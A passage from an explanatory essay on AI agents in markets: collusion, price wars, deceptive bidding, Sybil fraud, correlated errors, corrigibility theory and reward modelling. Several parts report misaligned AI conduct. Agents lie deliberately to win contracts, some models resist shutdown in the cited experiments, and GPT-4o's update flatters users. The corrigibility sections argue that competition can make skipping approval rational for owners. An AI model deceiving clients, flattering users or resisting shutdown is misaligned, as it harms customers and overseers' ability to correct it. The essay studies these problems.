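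Bichler and colleagues found that the information an agent receives can matter as much as its instructions. Agents that read the full history, including rivals' prices, and set a new price every period kept prices high even when the products were identical. Other agents received only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose how likely they were to charge each possible price. When these agents faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. In some markets with one agent of each type, one agent posted a high price and the other learned to sell just below it, so customers overpaid both.

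These agents also earned more than slow-learning algorithms did, which gives sellers a reason to adopt them. Agents can also coordinate on more than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the market between themselves.

These agents were all aligned with their principals, since each was supposed to earn money for a firm and did. Closer alignment would probably hurt customers more, because the instructions that emphasized the owner's goal more strongly produced higher prices. Even owners who want to obey the law may not object to those prices, because competition law usually targets explicit agreements and the agents made none. A firm could instruct its agent to price as if rivals would never respond, but it would give up profit to benefit its customers.

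### Sales that triggered more sales

Automated traders can also move prices much too far in one direction. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index, already down that day, lost about 600 more points in five minutes and regained most of them within twenty minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the two US market regulators, traced the crash to a fund that wanted to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set its algorithm to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

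High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts. Such traders hold very little for more than a moment, so they soon sold the contracts on, often to one another. That increased trading volume, and the fund's algorithm responded to higher volume by selling faster. Suppose other trading amounts to $V_0$ contracts a minute, and traders resell each of the fund's contracts $r$ times. If the fund's sales settle at a steady rate $q$ per minute, then

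$$q=0.09\,[V_0+(1+r)q],\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{0.09\,V_0}{1-0.09(1+r)}.$$

With $V_0=10{,}000$, the fund sells at a steady rate of about 990 contracts a minute if nobody resells them, 1,960 if traders resell each one five times, and 4,740 if they resell each one eight times. Above about ten resales, the algorithm sells faster every minute until it has finished. The algorithm used trading volume as a sign of willing buyers, but part of that volume came from its own sales.

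At the worst point, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Prices recovered after an automatic five-second pause in trading. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), found that these traders kept to their usual pattern of trading when prices fell, though the market could no longer absorb it. The fund's algorithm may not have been the only cause. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose software had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is still in dispute.

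Better alignment would have helped, at least in part. The fund surely didn't want to sell at any price, and an algorithm that reflected its wishes more fully would have slowed down as prices collapsed. The high-frequency traders' programs, however, were already doing what their owners wanted, which was to avoid large holdings in a falling market.

### When every seller undercuts

The language-model sellers in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) fail in the opposite way to sellers that collude. Five firms sell the same good for up to 365 simulated days. A unit costs $1, and each firm pays $2 a day in overheads plus a 5% tax on its cash. Firms that run out of money leave the market for good. Customers look at a few sellers and buy from the cheapest.

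The three models that Karten and colleagues tested behaved differently when each customer compared three sellers. With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut one another until they sold below cost, and 87% went bankrupt. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt. Prices then rose to about 3.5 times cost, because the few survivors had little or no competition. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm failed, and prices settled at about 1.9 times cost.

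Karten and colleagues report that more visibility can make matters worse. They attribute this to firms seeing more of their rivals' prices and competing harder, but their experiment varied the number of sellers each customer compares. That number affects how customers divide among the firms. If all five firms charge different prices and each customer compares a random selection, the split is as follows.

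| Sellers compared | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If customers look at only one of the five sellers, a firm attracts no customers by undercutting the others, but if they look at all five, four firms sell nothing and still have to pay their overheads.

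Karten and colleagues first tried a remedy called a "stabilizing firm", an agent instructed to keep its price above cost whatever its rivals do. When customers compared three sellers, bankruptcies with Gemini fell to 7% only when all five firms had these instructions. When customers compared five sellers, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had the instructions. Unless the agents ignored their instructions, selling below cost can't be the whole explanation. A market in which the cheapest seller gets every sale may be too small to support five firms with overheads.

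The design exaggerates the danger in some ways. A firm that sells nothing runs out of its initial $500 in about 51 days, because the tax takes 5% of its cash every day. No new firms enter, although a survivor charging three and a half times its costs would normally attract competitors.

An agent that bankrupts its owner has failed its principal, so better alignment or competence would help here. The results for Sonnet suggest that some models already avoid bankruptcy. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to stabilise the market. With it present, 68% of the untrained firms survived, compared with none before the training, and prices settled near $2.

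That price is twice the cost, and Karten and colleagues' score for "economic alignment" doesn't directly penalise it. The score averages stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and the agents' profits, so a group of sellers that quietly held prices up could do well on it. The outcome that Karten and colleagues count as a cure for a price war could look to a competition authority like the behaviour that worried Fish and colleagues.

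### Bidders who exaggerate

Competition can also reward sellers for misleading customers about quality. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, from technology consulting to retail. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client, which chose a winner based on the agents' public statements and could not check them. After a session, an agent could reflect on what had happened and rewrite its own instructions once.

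At the start, with no instructions about honesty, the six models already exaggerated, making at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions, but they won no more than 10% of contracts. After rewriting their instructions, they won 20–48%. The share of their statements containing a falsehood also rose for every model, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. The falsehoods were mostly deliberate. In its written reflections, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns, and in these runs the agents recognised all of their own false claims that the auditor, also GPT-4o, had identified.

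Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rival strategy could spread in a population that uses it. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had only one round of rewriting and no population in which strategies could spread. It is also unclear whether lying won the contracts. Gemini won every contract when it reflected with the aim of being honest, so reflection itself may account for much of the improvement. Agents allowed to deceive lied more than the others but won no more often, and in some pairings they won less often.

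However, agents guided to be honest still made false claims. False statements appeared in a smaller share of their turns, but the Gemini and Kimi agents made more false claims per session than agents without that guidance. Deceptive strategies also transferred better. When agents took a strategy from one scenario to nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won every time with deception, while Qwen won 67% of the time with honesty.

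Whether these agents were misaligned depends on what a bidder's owner wants, since their only assigned goal was to be selected. An owner who fears lawsuits or a bad reputation would want fewer lies, and a better-aligned agent would tell fewer. If the owner faces no consequences for broken promises, better alignment with the owner does not protect the client. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports a related problem when training itself rewarded success with an audience.

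### One seller with many names

Reputation is the usual answer to dishonest sellers, but it works only if sellers can't easily escape a bad reputation. Agent Bazaar tests this in its second market, where twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. Buyers see a description, a price and the seller's rating. In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, a single dishonest principal controls some of the sellers. Their cars are all in poor condition, but the sellers describe them as better than they are, each in its own writing style. When a seller's rating falls below 0.3, the principal replaces it with a new seller, whose rating starts at 0.8.

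With three fake sellers out of twelve, fraudulent sales made up less than 5% of revenue. With nine, they made up 10–17%, depending on which model the buyers ran on. Buyers avoided most of the fraud even when three-quarters of the sellers were fake, but bids fell from about ten a round to six. Karten and colleagues attribute this to growing suspicion, although there were also fewer honest sellers.

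Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while fake sellers' ratings fell to 0.4–0.5, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Buyers told to compare the price, rating and description reduced the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30% when half the sellers were fake. Further training raised the detection rate from 88% to 92%.

The dishonest seller's agent was perfectly aligned with its principal, and a more obedient agent would only have made the fraud more efficient. The buyers' agents were also aligned with their principals but lacked skill. Making them more skilled protects buyers until sellers learn to write descriptions that get past them. The simulation left out this adaptation because its design fixed the fraudsters' strategy. New identities were also free in the simulation. AI greatly reduces the work of running a fake shop, but a marketplace could make it expensive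 again by charging a deposit for each new seller.

### The same mistake everywhere

The failures so far involve agents with conflicting interests. Agents can also cause trouble by making the same mistake at the same time, even if they never interact. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models share many weaknesses too.

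Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models only on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong, since two good models agree whenever both are right. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random guessing would have produced 33%. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models answered the same 160 questions wrongly, out of more than 12,000, and on some of them all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

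Some of this overlap in errors may be harmless, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. The models in these studies also date from 2024 or earlier. If errors still become more alike as accuracy improves, today's models make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

Kim and colleagues studied the effect on hiring. They had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same people and reject the other 75%. When the firms used different models, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews, roughly the share expected if only five or six firms had judged independently. Some of those applicants were presumably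 unsuitable, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

Some applicants can benefit when all firms use the same model. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. The firms they turned down hired somebody else. Firms did worst with a single shared model, since the best applicants were less likely to be hired. They did best when each used the latest model from one of several companies, although those models had more errors in common than randomly selected models did. A firm therefore has good reason to pick the most accurate model available, and little reason to pick an unusual one just to give the applicants it rejects a second chance elsewhere.

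Shared errors are also harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when several agents fail in the same way, their agreement looks like confirmation. Kim and colleagues measured a version of this by having one model grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

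No agent in these cases is working against its principal. A résumé screener that overlooks a good applicant has made an error, and fewer errors would help everyone. But aligning each screener more closely with its employer doesn't make 20 employers' errors any less alike, and none of the screeners acts on behalf of the applicant they all reject.

### Marketplaces built for agents

Similar problems appear in the marketplaces that AI companies and researchers have begun to build for agents. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Karten and colleagues report that leading models independently formed what amounted to price cartels and exploited monopolies when they had them. Agents can undercut each other into bankruptcy in one simulated market and fix prices in another, so results from a single market design are a poor guide to how agents will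 behave in general.

Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses and negotiate with the businesses' agents. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search worked perfectly. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

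*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that the main promise of AI agents is to make searching and negotiating easy. It also warns that agents may cause congestion and lead sellers to obscure their prices, so the market could work badly even though everyone has good reason to use an agent. The preference for first offers is a simpler problem, because the customers' agents are failing the people they work for. An agent that waited for a few more offers would serve its customer better, whatever other customers' agents did. If enough agents waited, businesses would also have less reason to spend money to reply first and more reason to improve what they offer.

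## Which corrigibility results need one AI and one person in charge?

When an AI agent fixes prices or lies to customers, somebody must be able to switch it off or change it. An AI that lets its principal do this is corrigible. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to resist, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if somebody stops it or gives it a different one. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this reason and proved that some of them work, mostly for one AI and one person.

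Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what an AI with a shutdown button should do:

1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other AI systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

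The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. An AI that values shutting down less than working has a reason to protect itself from the button, and one that values it more may misbehave so that somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues examined a way of making the two equally attractive. Let $U_N$ be the AI's utility from its normal task and $U_S$ its utility from shutting down properly. If it takes action $a$ and somebody then presses the button, it receives $U_S+f(a)$, where

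$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid \text{no press},a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid \text{press},a].$$

The AI then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to influence that choice, or even to keep the button working. For example, if it is writing software for construction machines, and software that ignores shutdown commands is slightly cheaper to write, it will write that version.

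The compensation can also encourage the AI to press its own button. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation for a press is then 10, so the AI gets 10 however the coin lands.

Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all five requirements. The fourth requirement also has a gap in a market, because it covers systems that an AI builds but not services it hires from other companies.

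### Why an uncertain AI would ask first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach that relies on the AI being unsure what people want. In the game, an AI can act at once, switch itself off, or ask a person, who then either approves the action or switches the AI off. The AI's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows whether the action is good for them.

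Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The AI's three options are then worth

$$\text{act: }0.6(10)+0.4(-10)=2,\qquad\text{switch off: }0,\qquad\text{ask: }0.6(10)+0.4(0)=6.$$

Asking is worth 4 more than acting, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person never chooses wrongly, an AI that thinks an action could turn out either good or bad does best by asking. It doesn't need a separate rule requiring it to obey.

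The result weakens if people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth $6-10e$, so the AI does better to act alone once $e$ exceeds 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that errors in the AI's model of what people value can also remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

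### The same AI with competitors

The original game assumes a fixed environment, so nothing else happens while the AI waits. In a market, customers and rivals respond to the delay, and a customer may buy from a faster seller. If waiting loses business worth $c$, asking is worth $6-c$, so acting without asking, which is worth 2, is better once $c$ exceeds 4.

An AI that stops asking for this reason is still serving its owner's interests. If $c$ is 5, the owner gets 2 when the AI acts alone and only 1 when it asks, so the owner would remove the approval step too. The threshold also falls as the AI becomes more reliable. If an action has only a 1% chance of losing 10, asking avoids an expected loss of just 0.1, so asking is worse than acting alone whenever the delay loses more than that.

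*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines the assumptions that asking the person has no downside, that the person is rational, and that the game lasts one round. In a game with more rounds, switching the AI off also removes its chance to learn and act later.

Switching the AI off also achieves less when the assumption of one decisive system fails. Suppose the harm falls on the public, and a rival would take the harmful action anyway with probability $r$. Switching this AI off then prevents an expected harm of only $4(1-r)$. With ten rivals, each of which independently has a 20% chance of taking the action, $r=1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$, and switching the AI off prevents an expected harm of about 0.43 instead of 4.

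The two changes reinforce each other. An owner who cares about harm to the public, no matter who causes it, gains $4(1-r)-c$ from an AI that asks. With these ten rivals, asking is worse than acting if the loss from delay, $c$, is more than 0.43.

### More AIs, or an AI that knows more

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, January 2025) extended the off-switch game to two AI agents that one person can advise. In one version, an agent defends a computer network against an adversary. The paper proved that if the person always advises well, the defender has an incentive to ask for advice whenever it is suitably uncertain about the payoffs. The defender never gains by asking if the person answers at random. In this model, the person sees the adversary's move before answering, and the adversary gets no further advantage from the delay, whereas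 a business rival would usually act in the meantime.

In another version, both agents want what the person wants. When neither agent's best action depended on the other's, the agents asked the person more readily as the person became more rational. But when the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, Dable-Heath and colleagues found cases where a more rational person made them less likely to ask. These cases come from particular payoff tables, so they don't show how common the problem is.

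Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, studied when agents that would individually ask a person before acting still do so as a group. In their main model, two agents serve one fallible person. They proved that if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is. The argument extends to any number of agents, but the result can fail when the values don't add up this way.

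One of their formulas helps to explain why. Suppose an agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the person is. The agent asks if

$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

For example, two AIs in one company might each be deciding whether to move their department's records to a new format. With $\mu=2$, $\sigma=10$ and $\beta=10$, the limit is 5, so each would ask if it were alone. If having both departments on the new format is certain to be worth an extra 4, then one AI switching without asking raises the expected value of the other's switch from 2 to 6. That is above the limit, so the other does best to switch without asking too, though it is just as uncertain as before. Both switching without asking is now an equilibrium, even though each AI passed the test by itself.

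Agrawal and colleagues' theorems cover only cases with one person in charge. An earlier version of their paper illustrates this limitation with two nations, each with its own AI for responding to cyberattacks. If both AIs wait for human approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one waits, its nation gets 2 and the other gets 4. Agrawal and colleagues point out that both waiting and both acting are equilibria. If an AI thinks the other will act with probability $q$, its nation's expected payoff is $4-q$ if it acts and $6-4q$ if it waits, so it should wait unless $q$ exceeds two-thirds.

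This is easier to fix than the payment firms' dilemma, where each firm gained by dropping its fraud safeguard whatever the other did. Each nation only needs enough confidence that the other will wait, which a hotline or shared monitoring might provide.

Private information can stop an AI from asking its user before it acts, even when there is only one AI and one user. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

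| Value of running the code | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which gives an average of $(-1+5)/4=1$. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4=7/4$. The best joint plan bypasses the off switch in half of all cases, even though the assistant and the user want the same thing and the user makes no mistakes.

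Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell them everything it has observed. In the example, a full report would let the user approve only code that works, for an average payoff of 2, which is 1/4 more than the plan without a report. If writing and reading the report lowers the payoff by more than 1/4 per task, the assistant and the user are better off without it. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person a little more information made the AI defer less.

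### Putting obedience first

In the off-switch game, whether the AI defers depends on how much deference is worth. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead puts deference first. It gives the AI five objectives, in order of importance: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that no gain from the task can outweigh any of the safety objectives.

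Nayebi proved that an AI with exactly these objectives asks in every case in a one-round game, whatever the AI and the person each know. For games with many rounds, Nayebi proved a limit on how often an AI that has learned the safety objectives imperfectly violates them. This guarantee also covers AI systems that the AI creates, if they inherit the same objectives, but not an AI whose objectives an attacker has changed. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified AI will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

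All these guarantees concern one AI and one person. They don't by themselves ensure a good outcome, because an AI can obey perfectly while someone uses it badly. Nayebi therefore also assumes that the person switches the AI off whenever continuing would be worse than stopping.

Under Nayebi's ranking, delay gives the AI no incentive to stop asking before it acts, but the firm that owns it still loses from the delay. If waiting lowers the firm's payoff by 7, an AI with these objectives asks anyway and leaves the firm with −1, while an AI that acts alone gives it 2. The firm therefore has an incentive to replace the AI that asks.

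*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes such drawbacks explicitly. At each step, the AI decides whether to act or ask, and the person decides whether to trust it or check. Overman and Bayati give conditions under which the person can't lose when the AI gains by acting alone more often. The main condition is that a single function tracks how each side's payoff changes when that side changes its own strategy. In a simulation, the two sides learned to use oversight only near danger, and the AI completed its task without a safety violation.

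Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications that a designer can meet by choosing suitable costs and penalties. That may be possible inside one company, but in a competitive market, customers and rivals also affect what a delay costs, and the designer can't control their behaviour.

| Guarantee | AI systems | People in charge | Can asking be costly? | AIs outside the person's control |
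|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | One | One | No | None |
| Garber and colleagues | One | One | No | None |
| Dable-Heath and colleagues | Two in the basic versions | One | No | An adversary in one version |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Two, or more if values add up | One | No | None in the theorems |
| Nayebi | One, plus any it creates | One | No | None |
| Overman and Bayati | One | One | Yes | None |

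In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much corrigibility people need. He offers no new theorem and, like most of this work, considers one agent at a time. He redefines the problem so that an AI has to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances. For arguments about human extinction, these are cases where the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and somebody has asked it to stop. Thorstad argues that the existing theorems don't show that this narrower requirement is hard to meet, since an urgent request is evidence that something is wrong, and an AI that cares at all about people would take it seriously.

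That is a reasonable criticism of arguments about a single AI that knowingly causes a catastrophe. It is less helpful when many systems each contribute a little to the harm, because each could correctly judge that its own actions wouldn't cause a catastrophe, so none would be required to stop.

### Who may press the button?

Soares and colleagues always refer to "the programmers", as if only the people who build an AI were entitled to correct it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent usually serves several principals, including its developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones.

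Suppose a hospital rents a scheduling assistant from a software company, which built it on another developer's model. The developer finds a fault and wants to suspend the model tonight, but the hospital needs the assistant to allocate beds. Under the off-switch theorem, an AI would defer to whichever of the two it serves. But the theorem assumes one recognised principal, which is missing here, so it gives no reason to prefer serving either one. A contract could settle this by specifying who may suspend the service and when, but people have to negotiate it, and patients, who are also affected, usually aren't a party to it.

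### Would customers choose an AI they can stop?

The original theorem helps explain why many would. If customers bear the consequences of an AI's mistakes, a product that asks first is worth $4-c$ more to them in the example. As long as delays do little harm, competition favours corrigible products. A business, for instance, wants to be able to stop its accounting agent from paying the wrong supplier.

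Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a designer who sells to customers without knowing exactly what each one wants. The AI was most valuable when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain increased its incentive to ask but reduced its value, especially when it had more possible actions. Competition for such customers would therefore penalise both needless questions and overconfidence. That isn't bad for safety, but a developer who wants extra caution would have little room to add it.

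Some methods of preventing resistance would give customers worse results. Thorstad discusses a training method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that makes an agent indifferent to how long it runs. In Thorstad's example, an agent can collect a second coin if it first extends a short game. An ordinary agent extends the game, but the indifferent one chooses at random between the short game and the long one. It performs as well as possible in whichever game it chooses, but it often collects fewer coins than the ordinary agent, and Thorstad notes that the difference can be arbitrarily large.

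AI products have differed in how readily they accept shutdown, so customers may be able to choose between them on that basis. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of 13 models resisted shutdown 88–95% of the time while solving maths problems. When researchers told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a later test by Google DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. These models are now well over a year old, and the experiment did not study markets, but it does suggest that a careful customer could get control over most products by asking for it clearly.

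Customers have much less reason to want control when other people bear the harm. Suppose that in the bad case the action gives the customer 2 and outsiders −12, so the total is still −10. A customer whose AI asks for permission will approve every time and get $0.6(10)+0.4(2)-c=6.8-c$. An AI that never asks gives the customer 6.8. Any delay then makes the AI that asks worse for the customer, and its asking protects nobody. Competition can therefore undermine the assumption that the designer sets the AI's objective. A developer may train its AI to ask, but if customers choose faster products, AIs that ask become rarer.

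A different problem arises when the customer depends on the AI. Suppose that switching it off also interrupts a service the customer needs, causing a loss of $D$. Asking is then worth $6-0.4D$, because the person loses $D$ whenever they stop a harmful action. If $D$ is 5, asking is worth 4, so acting alone is better if delay reduces that value by more than 2. If $D$ is above 10, the person will approve the harmful action because an interruption would be worse, even though the AI is as corrigible as before.

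Customers can reduce $D$ by keeping a backup system or staff who remember how to do the work. Both cost money every day but help only in an emergency, so a business under pressure to cut costs may give them up. Suppliers may also profit from making their products hard to replace. A company that insists on an off switch when it buys an AI system could therefore be unable to use the switch a few years later.

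### Stopping a system and stopping an activity

Corrigibility protects a firm against its own system's mistakes, even in a crowded market. If an AI is about to delete its owner's customer records, no rival will delete them instead, so $r$ is zero and the switch prevents the entire loss. The firm can then repair the system and restart it. Competition doesn't remove this protection as long as the firm can withstand the delays and shutdowns.

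Even if each firm can switch off its own AI, society may not be able to stop an activity that many firms carry out. If one payment company switches off an AI that has dropped its fraud safeguard, customers can move to a rival that has dropped it too. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues more broadly that a harmful economic process can continue after any one agent in it is removed. Every AI involved might pass every test of corrigibility, since each would stop if its own principal told it to.

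Stopping the activity requires authority over all the systems involved. Exchanges have this authority. The five-second pause that ended the worst of the 2010 flash crash applied to every trader in the market for those futures, whatever software they used. A law can have a similar effect. If a ban reduced each of the ten rivals' chances of taking the harmful action from 20% to 1%, $r$ would fall to about 10%, and switching off one AI would again prevent about 3.6 of the original 4. Firms can obey such a ban only if they can stop their own systems, so collective control requires both corrigible systems and an authority over all of them.

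Concentrated AI development could make shutdown easier. If hundreds of products rely on the same model, its developer can stop them all by withdrawing it, and a government would need to persuade only one company. But customers could move to another developer or to an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Those who couldn't move would all lose the service at once, so the more an economy relies on a model, the more disruptive it would be to switch it off.

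## What does a reward model secure when market success decides which AI spreads?

Developers try to train an AI to behave well from the start because switching it off is disruptive once people rely on it. They can't write a formula for a good answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. Reward modelling turns many such judgements into a score that is used to train the AI.

### From human choices to a score

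A language model writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same request $x$. A person picks the better one, and the developer collects many such choices.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score $r(x,y)$. The scores have to fit the choices people made. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

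$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point more wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points more wins 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a high score means people would choose the answer over most others, which doesn't make it good.

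In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a formula for the result when there are only two possible answers. If the model originally chose each of them half the time, it ends up choosing $y_1$ with probability

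$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}},$$

where $\gamma$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 73% of people prefer $y_1$. With $\gamma=1$, the trained model gives that answer 73% of the time, but with $\gamma=4$ it does so 98% of the time. Strong training can turn a moderate preference among raters into something the model does almost always.

A rater compares two answers to one request, such as two sales pitches. That comparison can't show what happens once every company uses the winning pitch, and raters rarely include the people a sale harms.

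### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government tries to use them to steer the economy. In its common modern form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose raters' scores give equal weight to quality and flattery, which vary independently and by the same amount across answers. If a developer takes the highest-scoring of 100 answers, it will on average be both better and more flattering than usual, each by 1.8 standard deviations. Selecting by score therefore still improves quality. It lowers quality only if the two conflict, as when an answer can't both praise a business plan and point out its fatal flaw.

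*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that a measured task can completely crowd out an unmeasured one. In one example, a contractor renovates a house, and the homeowner can measure how fast the work goes but not how careful it is. For a fixed wage, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for both speed and care. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends every hour on speed.

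If the contractor works 40 hours and the job's value is the hours spent on care times the hours spent on speed, an even split is worth $20\times20=400$. A bonus that gets the contractor to work 45 hours, all on speed, makes the job worth $0\times45=0$, so paying no bonus is best.

This result holds only if the two tasks compete for the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should reward the measured task more strongly if doing it makes the other task easier. An AI that learns to check facts because customers pay for accuracy may also mislead outsiders less. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, by contrast, accuracy had no price, and charging for tokens destroyed it.

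The same reasoning may explain why a publication pays a freelance writer by the word but gives a staff reporter a fixed wage. A developer can similarly protect its model by giving user ratings little weight in training. But the developer, like the freelancer, has no fixed wage. Its income depends on how many customers it keeps, so it can shield the model from the pressure to keep them only for as long as it can afford to.

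### After the training run

A reward model acts within one training run. Afterwards, the company decides which version to release, customers decide what to pay for, investors decide which company to fund, and rivals decide what to imitate. Sales, usage figures and public rankings influence all these decisions. In the Price equation, reward modelling affects transmission, which is the change from one version to the next, while the market determines which traits covary with fitness.

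Suppose a developer trains five candidate versions of an AI with the same reward model, and by chance some flatter users a little more than others. The developer releases the version that users return to most. If the correlation between flattery and return visits among the candidates is only 0.3, the released version will be, on average, about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. If each new set of candidates starts from the last release and varies as much as before, five releases add about 1.7 standard deviations, even though the reward model hasn't changed and nobody has trained the AI to flatter.

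### A flattering update

OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is an account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. When the company tried these on some of its users, people preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back every day if they had used it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version flattered users too much, but the company released it on 25 April.

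OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user ratings had also influenced the training, because the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. The results of OpenAI's tests before release looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users' approval affected both what the model learned and which version the company chose, but the published accounts don't show how much each contributed to the sycophancy.

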